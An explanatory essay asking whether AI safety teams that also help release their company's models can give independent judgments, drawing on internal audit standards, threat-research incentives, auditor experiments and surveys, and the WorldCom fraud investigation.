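# Can safety teams that also champion deployment give independent judgments?

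## What the dual role is and who holds it

A team holds a dual role when its employer expects it both to find fault with a product and to help that product win acceptance. This is common at the companies that build the most capable AI models. A company's safety team tests a new model for dangerous abilities before its release. The same team may also build the protections that make the release possible, and the company uses the team's papers to help present the model to customers, governments and the press.

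Outsiders rely heavily on these teams' conclusions. Labs commission tests from outside groups, but those tests mostly cover narrow technical matters, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. There is little sign that anyone checks how a lab as a whole handles risk. The judgment that a model is safe enough to release still comes largely from people whose employer wants to release it.

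The tension is older than AI. Internal auditors have checked the companies that pay them since the 1930s. Researchers at security firms warn the public about hackers while their employers sell protection against them. Both groups provide evidence about how having something to promote affects a person's judgment.

### Auditors, threat researchers and AI safety teams

An internal auditor checks whether their employer's precautions work. At a bank, the auditor might sample loans to see whether lending staff followed the approval rules. Internal audit covers more than the accounts. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes its subject as the adequacy and effectiveness of a company's risk management, control and governance processes. The auditor reports to the board of directors, typically through its audit committee, the directors who oversee the company's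 accounts and auditors. This service, which auditors call assurance, gives the board grounds to trust or doubt those processes.

Auditors' second job is to give advice. The *Glossary Comparison* (2024) from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, lists help with designing new policies, systems and products among an auditor's proper services. An auditor who has advised on a new payments system has a small stake in its success.

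A security vendor sells protection against hacking, and its threat researchers study the hackers. They take apart malicious programs, trace the servers behind an attack and sometimes name the person, group or state responsible, which is called attribution. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* (2026) is a typical example. It is written for decision makers and senior defenders, and surveys campaigns by groups aligned with Russia, China and North Korea. An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a skilled intruder that gets into a network and stays there. Guerrero-Saade (2016), in *The ethics and perils of APT research*, written while he worked for the vendor Kaspersky Lab, argued that research into state-backed attackers had turned people like him into intelligence brokers.

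Threat researchers' work also clearly promotes their employer's products. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) reports on threats and advertises the company's Vision One platform, directing readers there for the complete research, including technical details.

An AI lab's safety team examines a model. Gomez and colleagues describe the usual catastrophic concerns as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced hacking, and autonomous behaviour by the model itself. Labs publish safety frameworks, which are rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. Red teams, which attack or stress-test their own organisation's systems, do part of the testing. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is one example. The lab's leadership needs the results first, to decide on a release, and the public may get a version of them later. It is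 harder to say what the safety team promotes than it is in the vendor's case, because "championing deployment" covers several activities that have little in common.

### Four ways of championing deployment

The most visible way to champion a product is to publicise it. A threat researcher who talks to reporters about a newly discovered spy group is also showing what the employer can detect. A safety researcher who describes a model's startling skill at finding software flaws is also publicising how capable the model is.

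A less visible and probably more common form of the dual role among safety staff is building the safeguards that let a product ship. Someone who trains a model to refuse requests for weapon designs, or who builds a classifier (a program that screens what goes into and comes out of the model), has made part of the product. Any later verdict that the model is safe is partly a verdict on that person's own work, even if nobody asked them to promote anything.

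Employees also gain financially when the product sells if they hold shares or their bonuses depend on the company's results. This applies to auditors and threat researchers as well as safety teams, including people who neither speak in public nor build anything.

Last, a team may share in the release decision. Its testers must then weigh delay, cost and competition, which they could leave to others if they only reported results. When they decide whether a finding is bad enough to hold up a launch, the reasons for launching can influence how bad they think the finding is.

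Each of these can occur without the others. An outside contractor might build a safeguard but own no shares, and a tester who owns shares might have no say over release. Taking away the shares would not stop people from being tempted to judge their own classifier leniently, so announcing one reform doesn't mean a lab has dealt with the dual role.

### Independence and objectivity

Auditors distinguish independence from objectivity, though people often use the words interchangeably. The IIA's definitions apply independence to the audit function as a whole, meaning freedom from conditions that may impair its ability to do its work without bias, and objectivity to the individual auditor, as "an unbiased mental attitude". The 2017 definition of objectivity also required that auditors not subordinate their judgment on audit matters to others, but the 2024 definition omits this requirement.

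An organisation chart can partly show whether a critic is organisationally independent, because it can show who appoints the critic, who can dismiss them and who controls access to the evidence. It can't show whether the critic is objective, since objectivity is a state of mind.

Organisational independence and independent judgment can each exist without the other. An auditor who answers only to the board but hopes to run the audited department next year is organisationally independent, but may not judge independently. A safety engineer might report to the head of product, own shares and have helped write the safeguards, yet still tell the head of product that the model is not fit for release. She has no organisational independence, but her judgment may be sound. The case for such independence is that an organisation cannot count on finding or keeping people like her.

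### Five threats to a sound judgment

The accounting profession has sorted the dangers more finely. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants writes an ethics code for the profession, and in the current edition IESBA (2025) lists five kinds of threat to an accountant's duties, objectivity among them. Its examples for accountants who work inside companies are down to earth:

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the judgment. The accountant takes part in the employer's bonus scheme.
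- Self-review: people fail to judge properly what they, or their colleagues, did earlier. The accountant carries out the feasibility study behind a company purchase and afterwards chooses how to account for the purchase.
- Advocacy: promoting the employer's position goes so far that it spoils objectivity. The accountant has the chance to manipulate information in a prospectus to win favourable financing.
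- Familiarity: a long or close relationship breeds too much sympathy. The accountant is responsible for financial reporting while a close relative makes decisions that affect it.
- Intimidation: pressure, real or perceived, deters the person from acting objectively. The accountant faces dismissal over a disagreement about how to report a figure.

The first three threats correspond to ways of championing a product. Holding shares creates a self-interest threat, building safeguards creates a self-review threat, and publicizing the product creates an advocacy threat. The other two, familiarity and intimidation, come from having colleagues and a boss, so a safety team with no promotional duties would still face them.

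IESBA lets accountants promote their employer's position in pursuit of its legitimate goals, provided that what they say is neither false nor misleading, and holds that this usually creates no advocacy threat. This counts in favour of safety teams that speak well of their company's models. But the permission is for accountants acting as employees. IESBA also requires accountants in public practice who audit a company's statements to be independent, both in mind and in appearance. Much of the trouble with the dual role arises because a lab's safety researchers are employees by contract, yet the public often reads their reports as it would read an auditor's opinion.

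### The three lines model

The three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors first published in 2013 and rewrote in 2020, is the usual way to describe where a critic of this kind belongs in a company. Management is the first line, which runs the business and owns the risks. Specialists in fields such as compliance or information security are the second line. They supply expertise, monitor what management does and challenge it. Internal audit is the third line. It is independent of management and tells the board whether the other arrangements work.

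According to the 2020 text, the specialists are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their support and challenge feed into management's decisions. Internal audit protects its independence by taking no decisions that belong to management and by declining to give assurance on any activity that it runs or has recently run.

The IIA replaced that paper on July 8, 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the new version keeps the core structure and still bars internal audit from taking on management's authority. The IIA also accepts, on its *Statements of Position* page, that a head of audit may take on specialist risk duties as long as safeguards protect the audit function's independence.

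Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, doubts that the categories work. An information security department designs and operates controls, which is management's work, but it also monitors and challenges other people's controls, which is the specialists' work. Marks asks whether it sits in both lines, and what decision by a board or an executive the model would change. The same objection applies to AI labs, where a safety team that builds a classifier and then measures how often the classifier fails is both operating a control and challenging it. Under the model, though, such a team is clearly not internal audit, and having its leader report to the board would not change that. Schuett and others have proposed that labs set up a separate audit function, partly for this reason.

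Working auditors seem less worried about mixing the jobs. In a survey reported in the IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), 80% of audit and risk professionals thought none of the duties that auditors share with the specialist functions endangered audit independence. But this measures what they believe about their own independence, and people have trouble noticing when their own judgment has drifted.

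### Which way the second job pulls

A conflict of interest does not always make people say that things are safe. It pushes them towards whatever conclusion pays.

Security vendors have a commercial incentive to make threats look serious. TechTarget's *Cyber attribution* calls attribution a selling point in a highly competitive industry that uses research for branding and marketing, and adds that a plain report on an attack against cryptocurrency exchanges might get lost among all the others. The legal analysis *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* likewise notes that naming a culprit demonstrates a company's skill at finding sophisticated intruders and often brings good press. Vendors are therefore tempted to present the attacker as cleverer, the campaign as larger or the link to a foreign government as firmer than the evidence allows. The risk of losing credibility with customers restrains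 them somewhat, but exaggeration is exposed late, if at all.

An auditor, by contrast, is tempted to understate bad news. Schuett names capture by senior management as one of the limits of internal audit. Captured auditors come to serve the managers whose work they are supposed to check, and those managers have little interest in bad news reaching the board.

AI labs have reasons both to overstate and to understate risk, and two more terms from the IIA's glossary help to separate them. Inherent risk is the risk that would exist if management did nothing, and residual risk is what remains after management has acted. A lab has reason to describe its model as powerful, which tends to raise its estimate of inherent risk, and to describe its safeguards as excellent, which lowers its estimate of residual risk. It is especially attractive for a lab to say both that its model could do great harm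 and that it has made the model safe, so each claim needs its own scrutiny.

The incentive to show impressive capabilities can also reverse. Gomez and colleagues describe how, under the labs' safety frameworks, a model that crosses a capability threshold triggers stronger protections. These require money and time, so a lab whose model is just below a threshold may prefer it to look a little less capable than it is.

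### What a verdict is worth

How much a reader should learn from a safety team's verdict depends on which verdict the team has an incentive to reach. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 20% of new models are unsafe. An independent team passes 10% of the unsafe models and 95% of the safe ones. A conflicted team passes 50% of the unsafe models and 98% of the safe ones. For 1,000 models, 200 of them unsafe, the results are as follows.

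| Invented figures | Independent team | Conflicted team |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models that pass | 20 | 100 |
| Safe models that pass | 760 | 784 |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| Unsafe models that fail | 180 | 100 |
| Safe models that fail | 40 | 16 |
| Chance of danger after a fail | 82% | 86% |

A pass from the conflicted team is still informative, since it lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to about 11%. But that is more than four times the chance that would remain after a pass from the independent team. A fail from the conflicted team is as informative as one from the independent team, and slightly more so in this example, because a team that wants to say yes seldom fails a safe model. The harm comes from the conflicted team passing unsafe models that it should have failed, which lets 100 through instead of 20.

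This result depends on the conflicted team passing 98% of safe models. If it passed only 95%, like the independent team, the chance that a failed model is dangerous would drop to about 71%. A verdict against the judge's interest keeps its weight only if the judge has no other motive for giving it, such as wanting to look strict.

A vendor's bias runs the other way, toward raising the alarm. Suppose 20% of newly found threats are serious. Independent analysts raise the alarm about 95% of the serious threats and 10% of the minor ones, while a vendor does so for 98% and 50%. The chance that a threat is serious is then about 70% after an independent alarm, but only about 33% after the vendor's. If the vendor calls a threat minor, the chance that it is serious is only about 1%, so readers can largely trust that judgment.

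Labs do not fit neatly into either case. When a safety team reports that its own model has an alarming ability, it may seem to be acting against its employer's interests, but the report can also serve as advertising. A finding that the safeguards failed, or that the launch should wait, is much harder to explain as marketing.

### Three questions to ask of any such team

Whether a safety team can report an unwelcome finding depends on who appoints and pays its members, what happens to their careers afterwards, and who can stop publication. An unwelcome finding is one the employer would rather not hear. For a vendor, that includes learning that a much-publicised threat is trivial.

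A safety team's formal freedom to give adverse verdicts proves little if the team has never used it. A record of adverse verdicts is better evidence, because a conflict of interest makes them scarce, as the arithmetic above shows. A record without any is ambiguous, because outsiders can't tell whether the team found nothing bad or kept quiet about what it found.

IESBA's test for independence in appearance is what a reasonable and informed third party, weighing all the relevant facts, would be likely to conclude. Outsiders can apply that test only if they have access to the facts. They can be fairly well informed about the work of threat researchers, despite the researchers' commercial motives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Risky Business* credits private companies' attributions with fostering transparency, because the companies announce their findings openly and release reports that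 are often quite detailed. A rival firm with its own data on the same intruders can look for mistakes. But nobody outside a lab can repeat a test on an unreleased model unless the lab grants access.

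## Who the critic reports to: evidence from internal audit

Most heads of internal audit report to both the board and an executive. The board, usually through its audit committee, decides what the audit department is for and who leads it. The executive handles its everyday affairs. Auditors call the first relationship functional reporting and the second administrative reporting.

The profession relies on this split to let employees criticise their employer safely. Other companies could copy it easily, since formally it only requires changing who reports to whom. So it matters whether the split changes what auditors find and what they are willing to report.

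### What the two lines cover

The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit*, an annual survey of audit heads, defines the functional and administrative reporting lines. Whoever holds the functional line approves the audit charter (the document that sets out the department's mandate) and the audit plan, evaluates the audit head and sets the head's pay. The administrative line covers day-to-day matters such as expenses, human resources and internal policies.

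The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require the audit head to report directly to the board. The board authorises the head's appointment and removal, and approves the department's charter, plan and budget. It should also meet the head at least once a year without managers present. The Institute regards reporting to the chief executive on administrative matters as leading practice, but accepts another senior officer if suitable safeguards exist. One of its examples of a possible threat to independence is an audit head who reports to the chief financial officer (CFO) and audits the treasury, which the CFO runs.

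The Foundation's definition places the audit head's pay in the reporting line to the board, but the standards only require the board to give senior management its input on her evaluation and pay. An audit head can therefore comply with the rules while the executives whose work she audits decide her bonus.

If the audit head, the board and management agree that one of the conditions is unnecessary, they may drop it, provided the head documents the reasons and what will compensate for it. A head who disagrees has no veto, but can record that the department does not conform to the standards and share that record with the board, management and any outside assessor.

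### Most listed companies use the finance chief

The Foundation's latest survey ran from October to December 2025, and 370 audit heads, mostly in the United States, answered the questions about reporting. It counts financial firms separately from the other sectors.

| Sector | Functional line to board or audit committee | Administrative line to CFO |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded | 95% | 78% |
| Privately held | 83% | 65% |
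| Non-profit | 79% | 33% |
| Financial services | 95% | 21% |
| Public sector | 67% | 9% |
| All | 85% | 38% |

At a typical listed company, then, the internal auditors formally report to the directors but answer to the CFO from day to day. This has barely changed. NeuGroup's *Internal Audit Debate* (2022) put the share reporting administratively to the CFO at 76% in that year's survey. Banks and insurers show that companies can set up these reporting lines differently.

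Auditors themselves would mostly prefer to report to the chief executive rather than the CFO. NeuGroup describes a LinkedIn poll by Richard Chambers, a well-known figure in the profession, that asked where internal audit should ideally report administratively. Of the 1,700 responses, 74% chose the chief executive and 9% the CFO. Chambers worried that CFOs steer audit work towards finance and away from other risks, such as supply chains or hacking, and that they may interfere without meaning to.

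One executive defended having internal audit report to the CFO. His chief executive was in effect the head of sales and would have made internal audit a low priority, whereas the CFO had once worked in audit and understood it. This is reasonable, since a boss who understands the work and has time for it can be more useful than a more senior one who doesn't. But the CFO also prepares the accounts, which are among the most important things for internal audit to check.

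### Are auditors stricter when they report to directors?

The case for the functional line assumes that auditors who answer to directors will report bad news more readily than those who answer to managers. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, tested this on 172 experienced internal auditors and found the opposite. They varied the level of fraud risk and who received the auditors' assessments. The auditors rated the risk lower when they reported to the audit committee than when they reported to management. The auditors also felt more personally threatened by reporting a high risk to the committee, and the researchers concluded that this fear had lowered their ratings.

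The result surprised the profession because lawmakers and stock exchanges had just spent years strengthening audit committees. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk*, which presents the study to practitioners, explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and accompanying exchange rules gave committees substantial authority over internal audit. Norman and her co-authors suspected that this power might itself threaten auditors' independence, since a committee that can remove the head of audit is another boss to fear.

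Auditors may also be reluctant to strain their working relationship with a manager, though the experiment does not establish this. A manager who receives a worrying rating may talk it over and fix the problem. If the same rating goes to the directors, it makes the manager look bad to people who can dismiss him, and the auditor still has to work with him afterwards.

None of this shows that companies would catch more fraud if their auditors reported to management. The manager who receives a frank assessment may be committing the fraud and can suppress the assessment. A milder warning to an honest director could do more good. A higher rating is also not necessarily more accurate, and participants in an experiment do not have their jobs at stake, so their fear may differ from what they would feel at work.

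Norman and colleagues also tried a remedy, having auditors break fraud risk into components and assess each separately, but it did not bring the expected benefits.

A decade later, Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, ran another experiment with experienced auditors, recruited in the United States and India. Some reported to the chair of the audit committee and others to the CFO. Chacko also varied the auditors' career prospects, as *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground* (2018) had done with 79 auditors. Chacko expected career auditors who reported to the chair to judge fraud and control risks more cautiously than those who reported to the CFO, but found no significant difference. This doesn't rule out a small effect in either direction, but neither this experiment nor the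 one a decade earlier found the extra strictness that one would expect from the rules.

### The audit head's own priorities

Reporting lines mostly concern the head of the department, but the staff do much of the work and listen to what the head wants. In *The Importance of the Chief Audit Executive's Communication*, d'Arcy, Kochetova-Kozloski and Hoos (2015) measured this by giving some internal auditors a message from their chief that stressed cutting costs and others a message that stressed effective controls. Each auditor then worked on tasks of low, medium and high ambiguity.

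The chief's emphasis influenced the auditors' judgments most when the task was highly ambiguous. In that case, it led them to remove significantly more controls and design less effective processes.

A finance chief can therefore influence an audit report without editing it. If he persuades the audit head that savings come first, her staff may carry that priority into their work, especially where the evidence leaves room for judgment. Deciding whether an AI model's safeguards are good enough takes a great deal of judgment.

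### Evidence from real departments

Experiments can isolate one influence, but they can't show how whole departments perform over the years. *Impacts of reporting lines and joint reviews on internal audit effectiveness* (Jung and Cho, 2022) used benchmarking data that the Institute of Internal Auditors gathered from 2007 to 2016. Internal audit was more effective where it reported functionally to the audit committee, but less effective where it reported administratively to the committee. It was also more effective where auditors and the committee jointly reviewed audit standards and procedures. These relationships varied with factors such as the complexity of the industry's accounting and the organisation's structure.

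The result for administrative reporting suggests that cutting management out altogether would be a mistake. Audit committees most commonly meet four times a year, according to the Internal Audit Foundation, so they are less able than an executive in the same office to approve expenses or get an auditor into a locked system.

Jung and Cho analysed records and did not assign reporting lines at random, so their result could arise because well-run companies may both give their auditors a line to the board and have good auditing for unrelated reasons. If the benefit is real, it need not contradict the experiments, because a line to the committee could improve a department's access and standing while making individual auditors nervous about recording a high risk.

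### Outsiders trust the chart

Reporting lines may also matter to investors. *The effects of internal audit role and reporting relationships on investor perceptions* describes an experiment in which 84 MBA students, standing in for ordinary investors, read a company's financial information and a report on its internal audit department. In one version, the audit head reported functionally to the audit committee and administratively to the chief executive. In the other, the audit head reported to the CFO both functionally and administratively.

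The students found the company's disclosures significantly more credible when the auditors reported to the committee and the chief executive. They also believed the audit department was giving more assurance, and their view of the reporting lines ultimately affected how much they thought the company's earnings were worth. Because the experiment changed both reporting lines at once, it can't show which one affected the students' judgments.

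The experiment also varied whether the auditors mainly checked the company's work or mainly advised it. This made no significant difference to credibility, although a reassuring reporting line did increase it. If other outsiders read reports in the same way, a company could gain trust by changing who its critics report to while leaving their mixed duties unchanged.

### WorldCom: a request for delay

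WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, ran one of the largest accounting frauds in history between 1999 and 2002. Its internal auditors exposed the fraud. Their leader, Cynthia Cooper, reported partly to the audit committee and partly to Scott Sullivan, the CFO, who was directing the fraud.

Much of it concerned line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data, which were WorldCom's largest expense. A company must subtract an expense from its profits straight away, but it can spread the cost of an asset, such as equipment, over several years. Sullivan's staff recorded line costs as assets, which made profits look higher. WorldCom's *Revised Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1)*, which the company sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in July 2002, lists five quarterly transfers totaling about $3.85 billion.

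Cooper's team had come close to finding them in late 2001, during an audit of capital spending. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, who joined WorldCom's board after the scandal, reconstructed the episode for the board in *Report of Investigation* (2003). When Sullivan heard about the audit, he wrote to David Myers, the controller, that they were not looking for a comprehensive one. In December the accounting staff sent the auditors a chart that listed $2.3 billion of spending under the heading "Corporate". This was about a third of the company's capital spending for the first three quarters of the year.

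Glyn Smith, one of Cooper's managers, asked what kinds of projects made up most of it. Beresford and colleagues could not establish what answer he got. In its final report, the team gave the figure as $174 million and noted in a footnote that this excluded line costs, among other things. The auditors were concentrating on operations and did not want to duplicate the external auditor's work. One employee also said the team had wanted to avoid appearing to dig in Sullivan's "backyard".

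The team returned to the subject in May 2002. By then Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's chief executive, had resigned, and KPMG had replaced Arthur Andersen as external auditor. On May 29 a member of the accounting staff told the internal auditors about "prepaid capacity" entries of roughly $800 million a quarter, which he said he did not understand. A few days later Myers emailed Cooper to ask what there was to audit in capital spending.

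On June 11 Cooper spoke to Sullivan, who explained that the entries were line costs. He asked her to put off the audit until the third quarter, and then to look only at the second quarter's figures, because management had some things to "clean up". Cooper continued the audit. Gene Morse, another of her managers, found the entries soon after he got access to the computerised journal. They were easy to spot because they were huge and in round numbers.

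Cooper and Smith took the matter to Max Bobbitt, the chair of the audit committee, on about June 12. Bobbitt had Cooper contact Farrell Malone, the KPMG partner in charge of the audit, and the three met the next day. Cooper thought the audit committee, which was due to meet on June 14, should hear what they knew. Bobbitt and Malone thought it was too early because her team was still in the middle of its work. They agreed that she should continue.

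On June 17 Cooper and Smith went from office to office. An accountant who had made one of the entries said she did not know what it was for. Her superior claimed not to know what prepaid capacity was and sent them to Myers. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he was not going to create any.

Sullivan met Bobbitt on June 20 and asked to delay telling the audit committee until the end of the week. Bobbitt refused, and the committee met that day. Malone told the directors that the accounting was improper, though Sullivan's defence seemed reasonable to some directors who were not accountants. They gave Sullivan until June 24 to document his case, which KPMG and Andersen both rejected that day. On June 25 the board dismissed Sullivan, accepted Myers's resignation, informed the SEC and announced that it would correct the accounts. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy less than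 a month later. Investigators eventually counted more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries.

### What the line to the audit committee contributed

Auditors are proud of this case, and some credit the reporting line. A post by AuditBoard, which sells software to audit departments, calls the case proof that a department with a courageous leader, reporting functionally to an audit committee, could hold fraudsters accountable.

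The bankruptcy court's examiner, former US Attorney General Dick Thornburgh, came to a less favorable view. *First Interim Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner* (Thornburgh, 2002) still described the department as reporting its findings directly to the audit committee, although he had found that the committee gave its audits only perfunctory attention. Seven months later, *Second Interim Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner* (Thornburgh, 2003) concluded that the department had not reported to the committee either functionally or in practice.

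WorldCom's organization charts had shown a "dotted line" from internal audit to the audit committee by 1997 and a full one by March 1999. But Sullivan, and the executive who oversaw the department before him, reviewed the audit plans and commented on draft reports. With Ebbers, they controlled the auditors' budget, staffing, pay and bonuses. Sullivan also seems to have decided at times whether Cooper would speak at committee meetings. The committee approved an audit plan each year but had no say when the plan changed, and it usually received only summaries of the final reports. Its minutes record no private session with Cooper from 1999 until March 2002, though Thornburgh thought the minutes unreliable.

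The department was also short of money. According to figures Thornburgh obtained, it had 27 staff, about half as many as its peers, and spent $87,000 per auditor, compared with $161,000 at those peers. The audit committee had seen the comparison of staff numbers. Ebbers also had the auditors compile a time-consuming monthly operations report. To win acceptance, Cooper's team concentrated on audits that would save money or find missed revenue, which earned it praise from Ebbers and Sullivan but kept it away from the ledgers where the fraud was.

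The reporting line to the committee cannot by itself explain the discovery in 2002, because it already existed in late 2001, when the same auditors let the $2.3 billion pass. Transfers for the next two quarters added another $1.7 billion. By the time of the discovery, Ebbers had gone, the company had a new external auditor, and Cooper's team was checking the journal entries instead of accepting other people's explanations.

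The reporting line had done little to help Cooper's team find the evidence, but it was valuable once they had it. It gave her someone to call who did not answer to Sullivan and could refuse him a delay. Without it, she would have had to press her case with executives who were trying to stop her, or go outside the company. Thornburgh called her approach to Bobbitt a rare, though laudable, exception in her dealings with the committee.

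Cooper's link to Sullivan did harm that an organisation chart would not show, because it kept staff from taking complaints to her despite her independence of mind. People in the property accounting group knew about the entries and disliked them, and some refused to process them. They told Beresford and colleagues that they had nowhere to complain, because they understood that internal audit reported to Sullivan.

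### What a reporting line can and cannot do

Reporting to the board can protect a critic from dismissal by the person she criticises, if the board really controls her appointment and removal. It can also allow her findings to reach the board when an executive wants to suppress them. But to produce findings, she also needs money, skilled staff and access to records.

Many audit departments that report to the board are still underfunded. In the Internal Audit Foundation's late 2025 survey, 30% of audit heads called their funding insufficient, up from 22% a year earlier. Of those who considered their work fully or almost fully aligned with the company's strategy, 59% had mostly or completely sufficient funding, compared with 29% of those who saw only some alignment. This may simply be because well-funded departments can afford to work on what matters most, but companies may also pay for auditors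 who make themselves agreeable, as Cooper's department tried to do for years.

It therefore helps an outsider to know how the board has used its powers: who set the audit head's last bonus, who approved the last budget and when the directors last met her alone. WorldCom's audit committee would have done badly on all three.

The directors must also be independent. Thornburgh found that new members typically joined WorldCom's audit committee at Ebbers's request, and that nobody on the committee systematically checked that they remained independent of the company. If the directors are as eager as the managers to launch a product, a safety team gains little by reporting to them.

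## Careers, pay and the risk of dismissal

Critics inside a company have their own careers and finances to consider, whoever receives their reports. A safety tester may hope to run a product team, own shares that would gain value from a successful launch, or fear being fired for an unwelcome finding. Most of the evidence on how such interests affect judgment comes from experiments with internal auditors and surveys of thousands of them.

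### Auditing a future boss

Many companies use internal audit to train future managers. Promising employees spend a few years there learning how the business works, then move into management. *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015) cites an Institute of Internal Auditors report that most Fortune 500 companies systematically rotate auditors into operational management. The practice brings in able people who know the business, but these auditors check the work of managers they may soon work for.

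Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, asked 74 internal auditors to respond to a management team with an aggressive policy on when to count sales as revenue. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were more likely to side with management. Giving the board more say over promotions, so that auditors would not need to please the executives, made the auditors even less objective. A stronger board had also failed to help in the same researchers' 2010 experiment on fraud risk.

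Hoos, Messier, Smith and Tandy examined promotion and reporting lines together in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*. They gave auditors from the gaming industry a consulting task about a company considering a major investment. Management favoured the investment, but the audit committee took a different view. Each auditor rated the business risks and then made an overall recommendation.

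Where internal audit was a route into management, auditors who reported to senior management gave risk ratings closer to what management wanted than those who reported to the audit committee. Where it was not, ratings did not differ significantly by reporting line. Auditors whose jobs were a route into management also made more favourable recommendations about the investment than other auditors did. To the researchers' surprise, auditors gave more favourable recommendations to the audit committee than to management, although management wanted the investment.

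Reporting to the committee kept ambitious auditors' risk ratings from drifting towards management's view, but a board member who read only the recommendation would have received the rosier advice. The sample is small, with 79 people spread across four combinations of career path and reporting line. The study also concerns advice on an investment rather than opposition to a manager's accounting, which may be why the committee helped in one respect here and did only harm in the 2013 experiment.

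Outside the laboratory, Christ and colleagues interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two audit committee chairs, then compared companies' records. Companies that rotated their auditors had poorer financial reporting. The difference was smaller where the audit department kept consistent leadership or supervision, where the audit committee monitored it closely, and where management gave it oversight and direction. A believer in strict independence would not have expected the last of these. Companies choose whether to rotate their auditors, so some other difference between them could explain part of the result.

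Even the head of audit sometimes holds the job only as a temporary rotation. FM Magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* (2013) describes programmes that send finance employees to run internal audit for three to five years and then return them to finance, often to work under the finance chief they have just been auditing. Richard Chambers, who then led the Institute of Internal Auditors, wanted the terms of these rotations to discourage people from returning to their old department. He also wanted rotations to last at least five years, and audit committees to examine closely how the audit head covered that department.

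The same temptation can arise at an AI lab without a formal programme. Safety researchers and the people who train models have overlapping skills, so a safety researcher may be judging the work of a team she would like to join.

### Told to drop a finding

Auditors can also face direct pressure. The research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors surveyed 494 heads of internal audit in North America (FM Magazine, *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit’s objectivity*, 2015). Fifty-five percent said someone had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding. Forty-nine percent had been told to stay away from high-risk areas, and 32% had been asked to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody.

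Some of the audit heads were told they would be fired. Others saw their budgets or staff shrink and took this as a warning. Not all of them gave in. At a large American retailer, the IT director wanted key findings deleted from a report on serious weaknesses in technical controls. The audit head, whose confidence in the quality of the work helped to settle the dispute, reported the findings.

Rittenberg, in *Ethics and Pressure*, put a similar question to a much larger and more varied group of 10,055 internal auditors around the world. Of these, 23% said they had at some time been directed to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding, and another 11% preferred not to answer. Among audit heads, 29% reported such an instruction and 5% declined to answer, while among junior staff the figures were 20% and 14%. Rittenberg suspects that a refusal to answer often reflects intimidation. If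 so, junior auditors face about as much pressure as audit heads.

The two surveys' figures differ widely even for audit heads, at 55% and 29%, though both are above a quarter. The surveys drew on different populations and worded the question differently, and people with a grievance may be more willing to fill in a survey about pressure.

Those who had felt pressure also said where it came from, and could name more than one source.

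| Source of pressure | Audit heads | Junior staff |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 38% | 15% |
| Operations management | 25% | 21% |
| Finance chief | 24% | 11% |
| Board of directors | 12% | 7% |
| Audit committee | 6% | 5% |
| Internal audit department itself | 9% | 44% |

The junior auditors most often named their own department. This may be harmless, since new auditors can mistake trivial problems for serious ones, and a good supervisor will cut the trivial ones from the report. But the head of audit may also be passing on pressure from above. A lab's head of safety could do the same, and executives would then never have to ask for a change.

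Auditors who refused to give in described subtler punishments than dismissal. Rittenberg lists exclusion from important meetings, gossip, denied requests for staff, and pay rises frozen in the audit department while other employees received theirs. Neither survey shows how often auditors complied. Some of the instructions also arose from honest disagreement about the facts, so the figures are not a count of suppressed findings.

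Outside auditors may face similar consequences. Walton College's *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* summarises research on audit firm partners who issue an adverse opinion on a client's internal controls. The researchers warn that the consequences could discourage these partners from issuing further adverse opinions when clients deserve them. Auditors who work for a separate firm still have this problem if their firm wants to keep the client.

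### Bonuses and the auditor's pen

Companies commonly tie part of internal auditors' pay to company results. FM Magazine's *Internal auditors’ job satisfaction higher with incentive pay, survey finds* (2014) describes a North American survey of 1,600 auditors in which about half of audit heads and 39% of audit staff received bonuses based on profit or revenue. Auditors with such bonuses reported greater job satisfaction and loyalty. The survey report found no loss of objectivity, but it relied on the auditors' own accounts.

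In *Incentives for dishonesty*, Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues (2017) measured how 95 internal auditors, recruited at two conferences in Germany, behaved when money was at stake. Each auditor had three minutes to find the ten wrong sums among 30, earning a point for each error found and losing half a point for each correct sum marked as wrong. Each then marked another participant's sheet using the answer key. For 50 of the auditors, these marks alone decided what people earned, and the auditors knew they could report any score without consequences.

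The experimenters paid the auditors in three ways. When each auditor earned €2 per point for their own work, the marks they gave were accurate on average, with a reported score of 6.07 against a true score of 5.96. When two auditors competed and the winner earned €4 per point, they marked each other down by 22%. When two auditors formed a team and each earned €1 for every point the pair scored, they marked each other up by 16%.

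Most of the auditors were honest. Under team pay, 35 of the 50 reported the true score, and 29 did so under all three schemes. The averages moved because of a minority, including eleven auditors who gave their teammate a perfect ten, a score only two people had earned. Incentive pay therefore does not corrupt everyone, but even when most testers are honest, one lenient tester can be enough to let a dangerous product through.

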